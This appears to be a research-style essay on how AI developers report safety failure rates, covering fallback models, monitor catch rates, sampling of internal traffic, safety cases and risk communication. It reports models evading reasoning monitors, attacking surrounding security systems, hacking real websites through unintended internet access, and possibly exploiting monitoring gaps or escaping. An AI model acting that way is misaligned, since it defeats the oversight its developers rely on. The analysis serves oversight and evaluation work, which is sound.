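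The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If so, the attack success rate measures how well two models and the switch between them work together.

| | Attacks | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model answers | 770 | 0 | 0% |
| Fallback model answers | 230 | 10 | 4.3% |
| The product as a whole | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |

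A customer of the product faces the 1.0% failure rate, whichever model is at fault. Reporting zero because the main model never failed would be like an airline leaving out crashes on subcontracted flights. But an engineer needs the 4.3% figure, because replacing the fallback may be the quickest fix.

The zero in the first row is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.39% on attacks like those 770. It reveals little about how the main model would handle the 230 attacks that looked most dangerous, because the safeguards had already removed them. That matters to approved organisations that use Mythos, since they get the same model with fewer safeguards. To measure the main model, testers have to turn off the handover so that it receives all 1,000 attacks.

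The same reasoning rules out comparing two versions by their "main model" rows. The safeguards affect which requests are counted in those rows, so a request counted there for one version might not be counted there for the other. The whole-product rates can be compared, as long as both versions faced the same attacks.

The share of requests that go to the fallback can also change after the card comes out. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the restrictions on work that could serve harmful ends, such as virology and toxicology. If the safeguards had been stopping 1,000 biology requests a day, about 850 would now get through. The product's failure rate in biology could rise or fall overnight without any change to either model, and the rate in the June card would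 no longer describe the current product.

Safeguards also affect performance on ordinary tasks. paddo reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards reacting to tasks that don't involve cybersecurity. The two models share the same weights, so the safeguards account for the gap. The model name on a figure therefore needs as much care as the numbers. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

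### Failures per monitored completion

Anthropic also reports misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single task. Most give it no real chance to misbehave; for example, an agent renaming a variable or summarising a file has nothing to sabotage and no restriction to evade.

Let *o* be the share of completions that offer a chance to misbehave, *r* the rate of misbehaviour when there is a chance, and *s* the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches. Ignoring false alarms, the observed rate is

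*o* × *r* × *s*

An observed rate of 0.01% is therefore compatible with very different values of *r*.

| Completions that offer a chance | Highest *r* if the monitor catches everything | Highest *r* if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, a model that misbehaved at every opportunity would still meet the description. There is no reason to think that Fable 5.1 does so, but a reader can't rule it out from the figure without also knowing *o* and *s*.

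Changing the unit also changes the reported rate. If a typical agent task takes 200 completions and each bad completion falls in a different task, a failure rate of 0.01% per completion is 2% per task. At that rate, ten million completions would include 1,000 cases of misbehaviour. That count is more useful than either percentage to someone deciding how many investigators to hire.

Monitoring still provides evidence that staged tests can't. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. A very low rate over many completions also makes frequent, blatant misbehaviour unlikely, provided that the monitor can detect it. Monitoring gives weaker evidence about rare opportunities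 for serious harm, which worry a safety board most.

A developer could get a better denominator by having reviewers label a random sample of completions for whether the model had a chance to fail, such as access to credentials it wasn't supposed to use. If it had one in 400 of 100,000 completions, *o* would be 0.4%. An observed rate of 0.01% would then mean that the model failed in at most 2.5% of those cases, assuming a perfect monitor. The risk report covers the last unknown, *s*, in a section on how well the automated monitoring performs.

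OpenAI monitors a narrower range of use, covering all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model calls tools. This takes significant computing power. A model that can act through tools has more ways to cause damage than one that can only reply, so a rate per tool-using request would have a smaller share of harmless cases in its denominator.

But OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop in *s* lowers the observed rate just as an improvement in behaviour would. If a monitor caught 90% of misbehaviour by the old model and 60% by the new one, the reported rate would fall by a third even if behaviour stayed the same. The problem may be growing. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra even better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Interpreting any trend in monitored misbehaviour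 therefore requires a new estimate of *s* for each model.

### Why OpenAI tests hard cases

OpenAI tests for unsafe responses using difficult requests from production (real use of its products) and from red-teaming. It warns that these cases are "not representative of average production traffic". A 10% failure rate on them would not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

Testers need fewer prompts to detect an improvement if they use hard prompts rather than ordinary ones, which both the old and new models would mostly answer correctly. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 47,000 prompts per model if the old rate was 0.1%, but only about 200 if it was 20%. Hard prompts also help engineers decide what to work on next, and they keep a test useful after models have learned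 to pass the easy ones.

Turning a hard-case rate into a real-use rate requires two more numbers. If a share *h* of traffic is as hard as the test set, the overall rate is

*h* × *r*_hard + (1 − *h*) × *r*_easy

If a model fails on 10% of hard cases and 0.01% of easy ones, and one request in 1,000 is hard, it fails on about 0.02% of all requests. Half of those failures come from the easy cases that the test leaves out, so a developer that worked only on the hard set could at best halve the overall rate.

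The way a team chooses hard cases can also favour one model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, but on different ones. If the team builds its set from the first model's failures, that model will fail on close to 100% of the set and the second on about 10%. The second will look ten times as safe, although the two would do equally well on a fresh sample of requests. Adding failures from several models reduces this bias, and so does choosing cases by topic before any model has answered.

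OpenAI's measure of hallucinations, or made-up facts, includes cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are a useful source of real mistakes, but as with Yellow Cards, many go unreported, and users are least likely to flag the most convincing errors. A lower error rate on these cases shows progress on the mistakes people catch.

### A single query or a whole budget

For prompt injection, OpenAI averages the success rate per query, which suits stray attacks that get only one try. For jailbreaks, it counts the model as having failed if any attempt in the attacker's whole budget succeeds. This suits a persistent human attacker, who still gets what they want if the model refuses 99 times and then answers once.

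Readers can also use the rate for one budget to estimate a range for larger ones. If 95% of requests survive one budget of independent attempts, between 90% and 95% will survive twice as many attempts of the same kind. The range widens quickly for budgets larger than that, and a new type of attack can produce a rate outside it.

The different units also prevent a direct comparison between companies. Suppose another developer reports a prompt-injection rate of 1.0% per query, while Anthropic reports 1.0% after 15 attempts. The other model's rate after 15 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 14%, and Anthropic's figure implies an average of between 0.07% and 1.0% per attempt. Even if the attacks were the same, the other developer's model could be as resistant as Anthropic's or 15 times as easy to breach on each attempt.

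An average per query also depends on how the attacks arrive. OpenAI published prompt-injection results for the earlier GPT-5.6 in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct attacks but higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. A company whose agent reads customers' emails needs the rate for these indirect attacks, not an average of both kinds.

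### Simulating 54,000 coding tasks

OpenAI came closer to a real-use denominator for GPT-6 Astra by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tests are based on work that people had given an agent, common jobs appear more often than rare ones, and nobody has to choose the weights. If both models attempt the same tasks, a change in the mix can't explain the difference.

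Saying that Astra had half as many flags as Sol leaves out the number of flags, which determines how strong the evidence is. If Astra had 10 and Sol had 20, two equally safe models would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. If they had 100 and 200, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The absolute rate also matters for decisions. Twenty flags in 54,000 tasks is one in 2,700, while 2,000 flags is one in 27. A company might deploy a model with the first rate but not the second.

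Even if a test raised no flags in 54,000 independent tasks, the upper limit on the flag rate would be about one in 18,000, and a busy agent service can run more than 18,000 tasks in a day. OpenAI cautions in the change log for the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

These figures come from OpenAI's own staff, who know the tool well and work in the company's systems. A small business might give the agent vaguer instructions, control its access less tightly and let it work on the only copy of the accounts. Flags also depend on what is visible to the monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the halving could come from missed misbehaviour. Checking a random sample of unflagged tasks from each model would help show how much.

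Deployment simulation can also be used outside coding. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on using it to forecast changes in disallowed content. Such a forecast can estimate how often failures will happen, and a hard-case test can complement it by finding enough failures to study. Checking the forecast against failures after release would show whether the simulated weights were right.

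### Which layer stopped the attack

Safeguards make a failure rate hard to interpret even if the denominator is clear. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of several variants of the same model, some with full production safeguards and one without the system-level classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous biology requests.

On a benchmark about evading biological screening, all variants with production safeguards refused. But an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused, unlike GPT-6 Astra when also tested without them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The failure rate with production safeguards was zero before and after the update, so the problem would not have been visible from that figure alone.

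The model's own refusal rate matters if the classifiers miss anything. If they let through 1% of dangerous requests and the model behind them answers everything, 1% of dangerous requests succeed. If the model independently refuses 99% of what reaches it, the rate falls to 0.01%. Real layers are rarely independent, since a disguised request may get past both, so testers should measure the combination as well as each part.

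A failure rate of zero measured with safeguards on is the right figure for an ordinary customer. The rate with safeguards off shows how much that zero depends on a single layer of protection. A buyer who gets special access needs a third test, run with the safeguard settings that buyer will have.

### Weights that outsiders lack

To turn Anthropic's benchmark into a forecast for real use, a reader would need two more numbers for each surface. One is the share of tasks that take place there, *u*ᵢ. The other is the chance that a task meets an attack, *a*ᵢ. The expected number of successful attacks per task is then

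Σ *u*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the success rate on that surface. Suppose computer use makes up 10% of tasks and meets an attack once in 10,000 tasks, while coding makes up 60% and tool use 30%, each meeting one once in 100,000. With Anthropic's success rates, the total is about 0.43 successful attacks per million tasks, and computer use accounts for 96% of it. This overstates the danger from a trap that an agent meets only once, because the benchmark rates allow 15 attempts.

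The developer knows the first set of weights or can find it in its logs. The second set is harder to determine, even for the developer. A monitor can count the attacks it detects, but an attack that deceives the agent and evades the monitor leaves a record that looks normal. The chance of meeting an attack is therefore probably higher than the rate calculated from the logs, and the error is likely to be largest on the surfaces where attackers succeed most often.

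## Checking the failure rates in a safety case

A developer that wants to show its product is safe enough to release has to estimate how often attacks occur, even if its logs are poor. The estimate belongs in a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a British defence standard, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A failure rate from a different application or environment may therefore not count as evidence.

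AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue for a similar conclusion.

### Splitting the top claim into pathways

The author of a safety case starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do this for an imaginary AI assistant. Several of them work at Britain's AI Security Institute. Their top claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, and it rests on three others:

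- Only one pathway, which they call Y, could raise the risk that far.
- With the safeguards in place, the risk through Y stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

A pooled failure rate is poor evidence for a claim about one pathway. In the earlier formula for the pooled rate, *r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, no term can be negative, so none can exceed the total, and

*r*ᵢ ≤ *r* / *w*ᵢ

The invented model had a pooled rate of 0.3%. Chat made up 90% of the tests, so its rate can't be above 0.33%. Computer use made up only 1%, so its rate could be as high as 30%. To show from the pooled rate alone that computer use failed in less than 1% of its tests, the team would have needed that rate to be below 0.01%.

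Even if every pathway meets its own limit, the product as a whole may be too dangerous. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

P(failure on any pathway) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ

This holds even if the failures are related, for instance because one jailbreak opens several pathways. Suppose a product has four pathways to a serious incident, with chances of 0.5%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.1% a year. The total chance is at most their sum, 1.0%, and at least 0.5%, the chance from the first pathway alone. If the pathways are independent, the total is 0.997%, so the sum is a good approximation for rare events.

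Twenty pathways at 0.5% each would all pass a limit of 1% per pathway, yet together they could reach 10%. Whoever writes a safety case should therefore set pathway limits that add up to no more than the overall limit. The probabilities being added must also cover the same period or amount of use. For example, adding the invented model's three rates gives an upper bound of 13.1% on the chance of any failure, but that bound applies almost only to people who do exactly one task of each kind.

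### A pathway missing from the list

Suppose the same product has a fifth pathway that nobody listed, with a 2% chance of a serious incident each year. The true total is then between 2% and 3%, but the total in the safety case is at most 1%. Further tests of the four listed pathways can't reveal the error, and making all four perfectly safe would still leave a 2% risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current methods because they often make no serious attempt to assess the whole set of pathways.

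The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of this kind that Anthropic discovered in its own February 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. The February report had not considered the platforms, so a failure rate measured with the classifiers on would not have applied to them.

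Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The rate of 62 in 133 million, or about one in two million, is a poor measure of the danger because it divides transcripts by exchanges, and hardly any of the exchanges were attempts to get help with a weapon. The relevant denominator is the number of contractors who tried to get such help, which may have been zero. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, and the review supports that. But if nobody tried, the clean record is no evidence that an attempt would have failed, and Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. It has since changed its rating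 of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely.

Anthropic's August report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could contribute to a catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research and escaping to outside computers. Anthropic claims that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He argues that dealing with eight anticipated dangers is weak evidence that the developer could deal with an unanticipated one, because it designed its defences with those eight in mind.

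A reviewer can check whether a developer's list of failure pathways is complete by asking outsiders to write their own list before they see the developer's. Suppose the developer lists eight pathways, the outsiders list ten, and five appear on both lists. If the two groups worked independently, a standard estimate of the total is 8 × 10 / 5 = 16. Together they named 13, so about three are missing from both lists. The true total is probably higher, since both groups will tend to think of the same obvious pathways.

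### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers have a standard way to separate how well a safeguard works from how often it has to work. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four levels of safety integrity and uses two measures of failure. For a protective system that acts no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, engineers estimate the probability of a dangerous failure each time it has to act. For a system that acts more often or continuously, they estimate dangerous failures per hour.

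| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The columns match if a demand arises about once every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. If demands are more frequent, the figure per demand makes the system look safer than it is. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in 10,000 would fail about once in 10,000 years if it received one such request a year, which is on the border between levels 3 and 4. If it received 1,000 a day, it would fail about 37 times a year, or 0.0042 times an hour, which is roughly 400 times the limit for even the lowest level.

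AI safety tests usually measure failures per demand. To get expected events per year, the developer has to multiply by an estimate of demand:

events per year = demands per year × failures per demand

If the developer can only say that there are between 10 and 1,000 dangerous requests a day, the classifier's expected failures range from 0.4 to 37 a year. More tests of the classifier won't narrow that range.

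The engineering standard uses calculated failure rates mainly for random hardware faults, which limits how well its approach applies to AI. It prescribes development practices to prevent design faults, including those in software. A jailbreak is more like a design fault because, once someone finds it, it may work for anyone until the developer fixes it. The failure rate per demand could then jump overnight from one in 10,000 to nearly one in one.

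### From red-team hours to harm per year

Clymer and colleagues use test results to estimate an annual risk, with time as the denominator. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as an unprotected model's answer. The result is a curve showing how many requests each red teamer got fulfilled after a given amount of time. When a red teamer does something that would get an account banned, the developer adds a separate team's estimate of the time needed to get a new one.

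The next step is to work out how many would-be attackers this delay would defeat. An attempt, in their definition, is a novice with less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks on causing large-scale harm. The annual risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The chance of success after time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. The uplift, or the risk that the assistant adds, is *R* with the assistant minus *R* without it.

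Safeguards lower the risk by making an attempt take longer. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected model, which would take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who would give up after 30 days gets much less far.

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt. On average, 0.1% would succeed without the assistant, 2% with an unprotected one and 0.3% with a protected one. The expected number of successes is then 0.02, 0.4 and 0.06 a year. The protected assistant adds 0.04 a year, or one extra catastrophe every 25 years. If 200 people a year make an attempt, it adds one every two and a half years, even though the red-team results are the same.

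The red team's curve is measured, but experts supply most of the other inputs, including the number of attempts, the damage and the success rate without AI. The safety case also relies on experts to judge that the test requests are representative and that only pathway Y matters. When a pathway contains many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to harmless work. If users can't get the model to do that task, they probably can't get it to do the rest, but the developer would have to justify this inference.

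Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. In their simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a developer that promises to respond within one month has time to spare. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, and a jailbreak that spreads on social media might well attract more. The method is also hard to apply to harms that take only a few requests, because the developer would have no time to react.

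### What Anthropic rates in words

In its August report, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. For each type of misalignment, the formula multiplies the chance that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that goes unprevented. The formula is sensible, but Anthropic mostly fills it in with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which can't be multiplied.

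Mowshowitz points out that "low" and "very low" have no strict definition either. Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to The Next Web, senior staff argued on both sides. The outside evaluator METR had made a similar objection to the February report, about a different risk. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a rating of "very low".

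The August report does give figures a reviewer can use, such as the share of AI use by Anthropic staff that the company monitors. One monitor checks a 25% sample of the potentially impactful actions that models take through the most common coding tools. For other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, the sample is 0.2%, plus anything another monitor flags. Anthropic argues that a model would need to take several harmful actions to cause a catastrophe, and that its staff would probably detect at least one.

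This argument depends on the sampling rate, as the formula for repeated attempts shows. If a perfect monitor checks 25% of traffic, 11 harmful actions must occur before it has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it checks 0.2%, about 1,500 must occur. If later filtering discards half the real cases, the number at the 25% rate rises from 11 to 23. On two of Anthropic's tests, its second stage of filtering discarded more than half. The calculation also assumes that harmful actions fall at random between monitored and unmonitored traffic, and Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

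Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, citing an earlier failure. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases, which Anthropic found only in a later review. That is about one in 47,000, which is reassuring if the claim is that such behaviour is rare. But if the claim is that Anthropic would notice promptly, the denominator is three, and Anthropic noticed none of the three promptly. With so few cases, this result is still compatible with a detection rate as high as 63%.

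### OpenAI's stages and pathways

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's safeguards among three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to the public. These stages need different denominators. During training there may be no users, so a rate per conversation is irrelevant. A rate per training run or per hour of running would be more useful. When staff use the model, the natural unit is a task, and after release it may be an account or a conversation.

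OpenAI reports that it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a response time, not a failure rate. A halt is a protective action that OpenAI should rarely need, so a safety case should give its failures per demand. The case should also include the chance that nobody gives the order. Suppose monitoring detects 90% of escapes and the halt then works 99% of the time. About 11% of escapes would continue, nearly all because the monitoring missed them. The case would also have to cover what a model could do in the 35 seconds after the order.

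OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two pathways to severe harm from GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. Criminals could misuse the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. The paper gives a rate for each pathway, but the rates have different denominators.

For misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. However, Astra may attract more would-be attackers, because it is the first model that OpenAI rates as critical for cybersecurity. If it attracted five times as many, slightly more of them would get past its refusals than with the older model. OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, so this is not an estimate of successful attacks.

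To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI does not give the number of tests. If there were only 30, Astra's true rate could be as high as 9.5%.

Adding 8.5% and 0% would be meaningless, because the first is a share of hostile requests and the second is a share of frustrating tasks. To add the risks from the pathways, OpenAI would need to estimate how often each situation arises in a year and how often the remaining safeguards fail.

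### What European and Californian rules require

Under the European code of practice, a provider estimates the probability and severity of each large-scale risk and reports its evaluation results to the AI Office. The provider can express each estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. The estimates are separate for each risk, although one risk can contain several pathways. The code does not appear to prescribe a denominator.

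California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The act, too, appears to leave the choice of denominator and breakdown to the developer.

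Anthropic (2026) has proposed a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to significant death, injury or damage. The definition doesn't specify a number of events per year, so two developers could apply it to the same test results and disagree.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, to some that it uses only internally. A failure rate measured in public use would be weak evidence about those internal models.

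### Whether numbers give false precision

Many people object to putting numbers on catastrophes that have never happened. An estimate of 0.04 extra catastrophes a year depends on guesses about how many people will try to cause one and how many would succeed, but it looks as reliable as a count of 12 failures in 100 tests. A board may forget the guesses once the figure is on a slide. A developer that needs a result below the threshold can also try different plausible guesses until the result is low enough.

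Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution if the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. Their argument is persuasive because a verbal rating such as "very low" also depends on a guess about how many people will try, and a reader can't change that guess to see how it affects the rating.

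Suppose experts expect between 5 and 100 attempts a year, and think the protected assistant raises the chance of success by between 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points. The added risk then ranges from one catastrophe in 400 years to one in two years. If the limit is one in a thousand years, even the lowest estimate exceeds it. If the limit is one in a hundred years, the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable results, so the developer hasn't proved its case. Reporting only a single figure of 0.04 catastrophes a year would have hidden this range.

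Using pessimistic guesses throughout only partly solves the problem, because the errors multiply. If a calculation multiplies five inputs and each is three times too high, the result is 243 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

The objection is strongest for pathways that nobody has thought of. A developer can describe how it searched for pathways and who checked the list, but it would have almost no basis for giving a figure such as 0.1% a year for the ones it missed.

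### Questions for each number

1. Which claim depends on this number, and would that claim still hold if the number were ten times worse?
2. What counts as one chance to fail? If the claim is about a year and the test is about a request, who estimated the number of requests, and from what records?
3. Would demand rise if the model became more capable or a jailbreak spread?
4. Does the number cover one pathway? If it is pooled, what is the worst rate it allows on the pathway with the fewest tests?
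5. How many failures and independent tests are behind it?
6. Do the safeguards in the test also run everywhere the claim applies, including on systems for staff and contractors?
7. Do the pathway figures cover the same period, and is their sum below the overall limit?
8. Which inputs are expert guesses, and does the conclusion survive the whole range that those experts consider plausible?
9. Who looked for missing pathways, and did any of them start without the developer's list?
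10. How soon would the developer discover that the number had changed, and what has it promised to do then?

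## Reporting the rates to a decision-maker

A board usually has time for a page of results but not for many questions about each number. How a failure rate is expressed on that page can change the board's decision, even if the rate stays the same.

### How the form of a number changes judgement

People tend to pay more attention to the numerator of a fraction than to its denominator, a habit psychologists call ratio bias. *How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) describes a 1997 experiment in which Yamagishi gave people death rates for well-known causes, sometimes per 100 people and sometimes per 10,000. Participants rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

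The choice of time period has a similar effect. Bonner and Newell asked 48 students to rate 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, once from the number of deaths per day and once from the number per year. The average rating was 13.23 for daily figures and 14.53 for yearly ones. The effect is modest, and 18 of the students gave higher ratings to the daily figures. Still, a company that reports 27 failures a day will probably alarm its board less than one that reports 10,000 a year, which is about the same rate.

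Ratio bias also affects choices. Pedersen (2016), in *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences*, asked 1,007 Danes to choose between the status quo and paying more tax so that more young people would complete an education. Describing the problem as 4,900 young people in 70,000, instead of 7 in 100, raised support for the tax by 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 17.3). Support rose from 26.8% to 44.3% when the description also gave the tax as 250 kroner a month instead of 3,000 a year. Inattention probably doesn't explain the result, since 88% of respondents later identified the correct number of young people.

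The way a rate is expressed can sway professionals too. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. One questionnaire went to all 1,487 members of a professional academy, and 409 replied. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, reports that when clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 patients like "Mr. Jones" would commit an act of violence, 41% would have refused to discharge him. When others read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% would have refused. Follow-up studies suggested that the percentage made clinicians picture one person who would probably do no harm, while the frequency made them picture violent patients.

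A later survey of 226 clinical psychologists, *Communicating Violence Risk*, found the same effect only among those who worked in forensic facilities. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the reader's experience as well as the wording.

The largest recent test is *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 5,520 people in Britain. In one preregistered experiment, participants rated risks of dying from Covid on a slider from "very low" to "very high", scored from 0 to 100. For risks between 1% and 20%, people who saw "x in 100" gave ratings about 10 points higher than people who saw percentages. The difference from percentages was about 13 points for "x in 1,000" and about 30 for "1 in x". Ratio bias can't explain the last result, because "1 in x" has the smallest numerator.

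These experiments show that people are inconsistent, but they don't show which format leads to the right decision. Clinicians who refused to discharge Mr. Jones may have been too cautious, or those who read "20%" may not have been cautious enough.

The evidence is mixed on whether people reason more accurately with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, than with percentages. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* asked managers to work out what a piece of evidence implied. They got 19.7% of the problems right with percentages and 38.8% with natural frequencies. The imperfect judge from the opening section poses this kind of problem, and "eight real failures among 98 flagged conversations" is easier to grasp than a pair of error rates. But *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* used an internet-security problem and found no benefit,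 with about 14.5% of answers correct in either format.

People who are good with numbers may be somewhat less affected by the format of a rate. Zhu and Feldman tested this in an online replication with 860 Americans. According to Chambers's summary in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making* (2023), the main analysis was inconclusive, but an exploratory one did find a weaker effect among more numerate people. A board shouldn't assume that its members' qualifications make the wording harmless.

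Format also affects the estimates people give. Freeman and colleagues found that participants guessed lower risks when answering out of 1,000 than when answering in per cent. Experts whose guesses support a safety case should therefore all answer in the same format.

Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages and adding one frequency out of 10,000 for balance. This is sensible for AI failure rates too, if every pathway has the same denominator. If a page gives chat failures per 1,000 and computer-use failures per 100, readers may make the same mistake as Yamagishi's participants.

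### How little anyone has tested on AI governance bodies

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether company boards or AI regulators decide differently when the same failure rate is presented in different forms. Applying the findings on clinicians and voters to boards and regulators is an extrapolation.

The closest study, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), compared a short card with a full report on a proposed AI system. Its 235 participants included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each read either the card or the report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This supports giving a board one page, but it doesn't show how to write a failure rate on that page.

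Other recent work relies on interviews. *Evaluation Cards (2026)* proposes a plain-language summary for regulators and a detailed view of the same records for researchers. The people interviewed generally liked it, but their approval is weaker evidence than better decisions would be. In *Between Rigor and Reality (2026)*, benchmark developers in industry stressed that companies need safety evaluations for consequential decisions. Researchers could run a comparatively cheap experiment by randomly assigning compliance officers to read one of several versions of the same results and asking each whether to release the model.

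### A one-page report

Suppose the company behind the invented model expects 60% of the model's tasks to be chat, 20% coding and 20% computer use. The company could report to the board as follows.

> The board must decide whether to release the model with all three functions. Company policy forbids release above a 1% failure rate. Each test was one attempt at a different task. The tests ran with all the safeguards that customers will have.

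| Pathway | Failure rate | 95% interval | Failures | Tests | Share of expected use | Severity of a typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.19% | 9 | 9,000 | 60% | Moderate: wrong advice that a user may follow |
| Coding agent | 1% | 0.46% to 1.9% | 9 | 900 | 20% | High: damaged or deleted files |
| Computer use | 12% | 6.4% to 20% | 12 | 100 | 20% | High: payments or messages that nobody can take back |

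> Weighted by expected use (60% chat, 20% coding, 20% computer use), the combined failure rate is 2.7%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 4.3%. That means about 266 failures in every 10,000 tasks, 240 of them in computer use. The usage shares are the product team's forecast. If computer use makes up 10% of tasks and chat 70%, the combined rate is 1.5%.

The pooled rate of 0.3% is missing because it reflects the test plan, not expected use.

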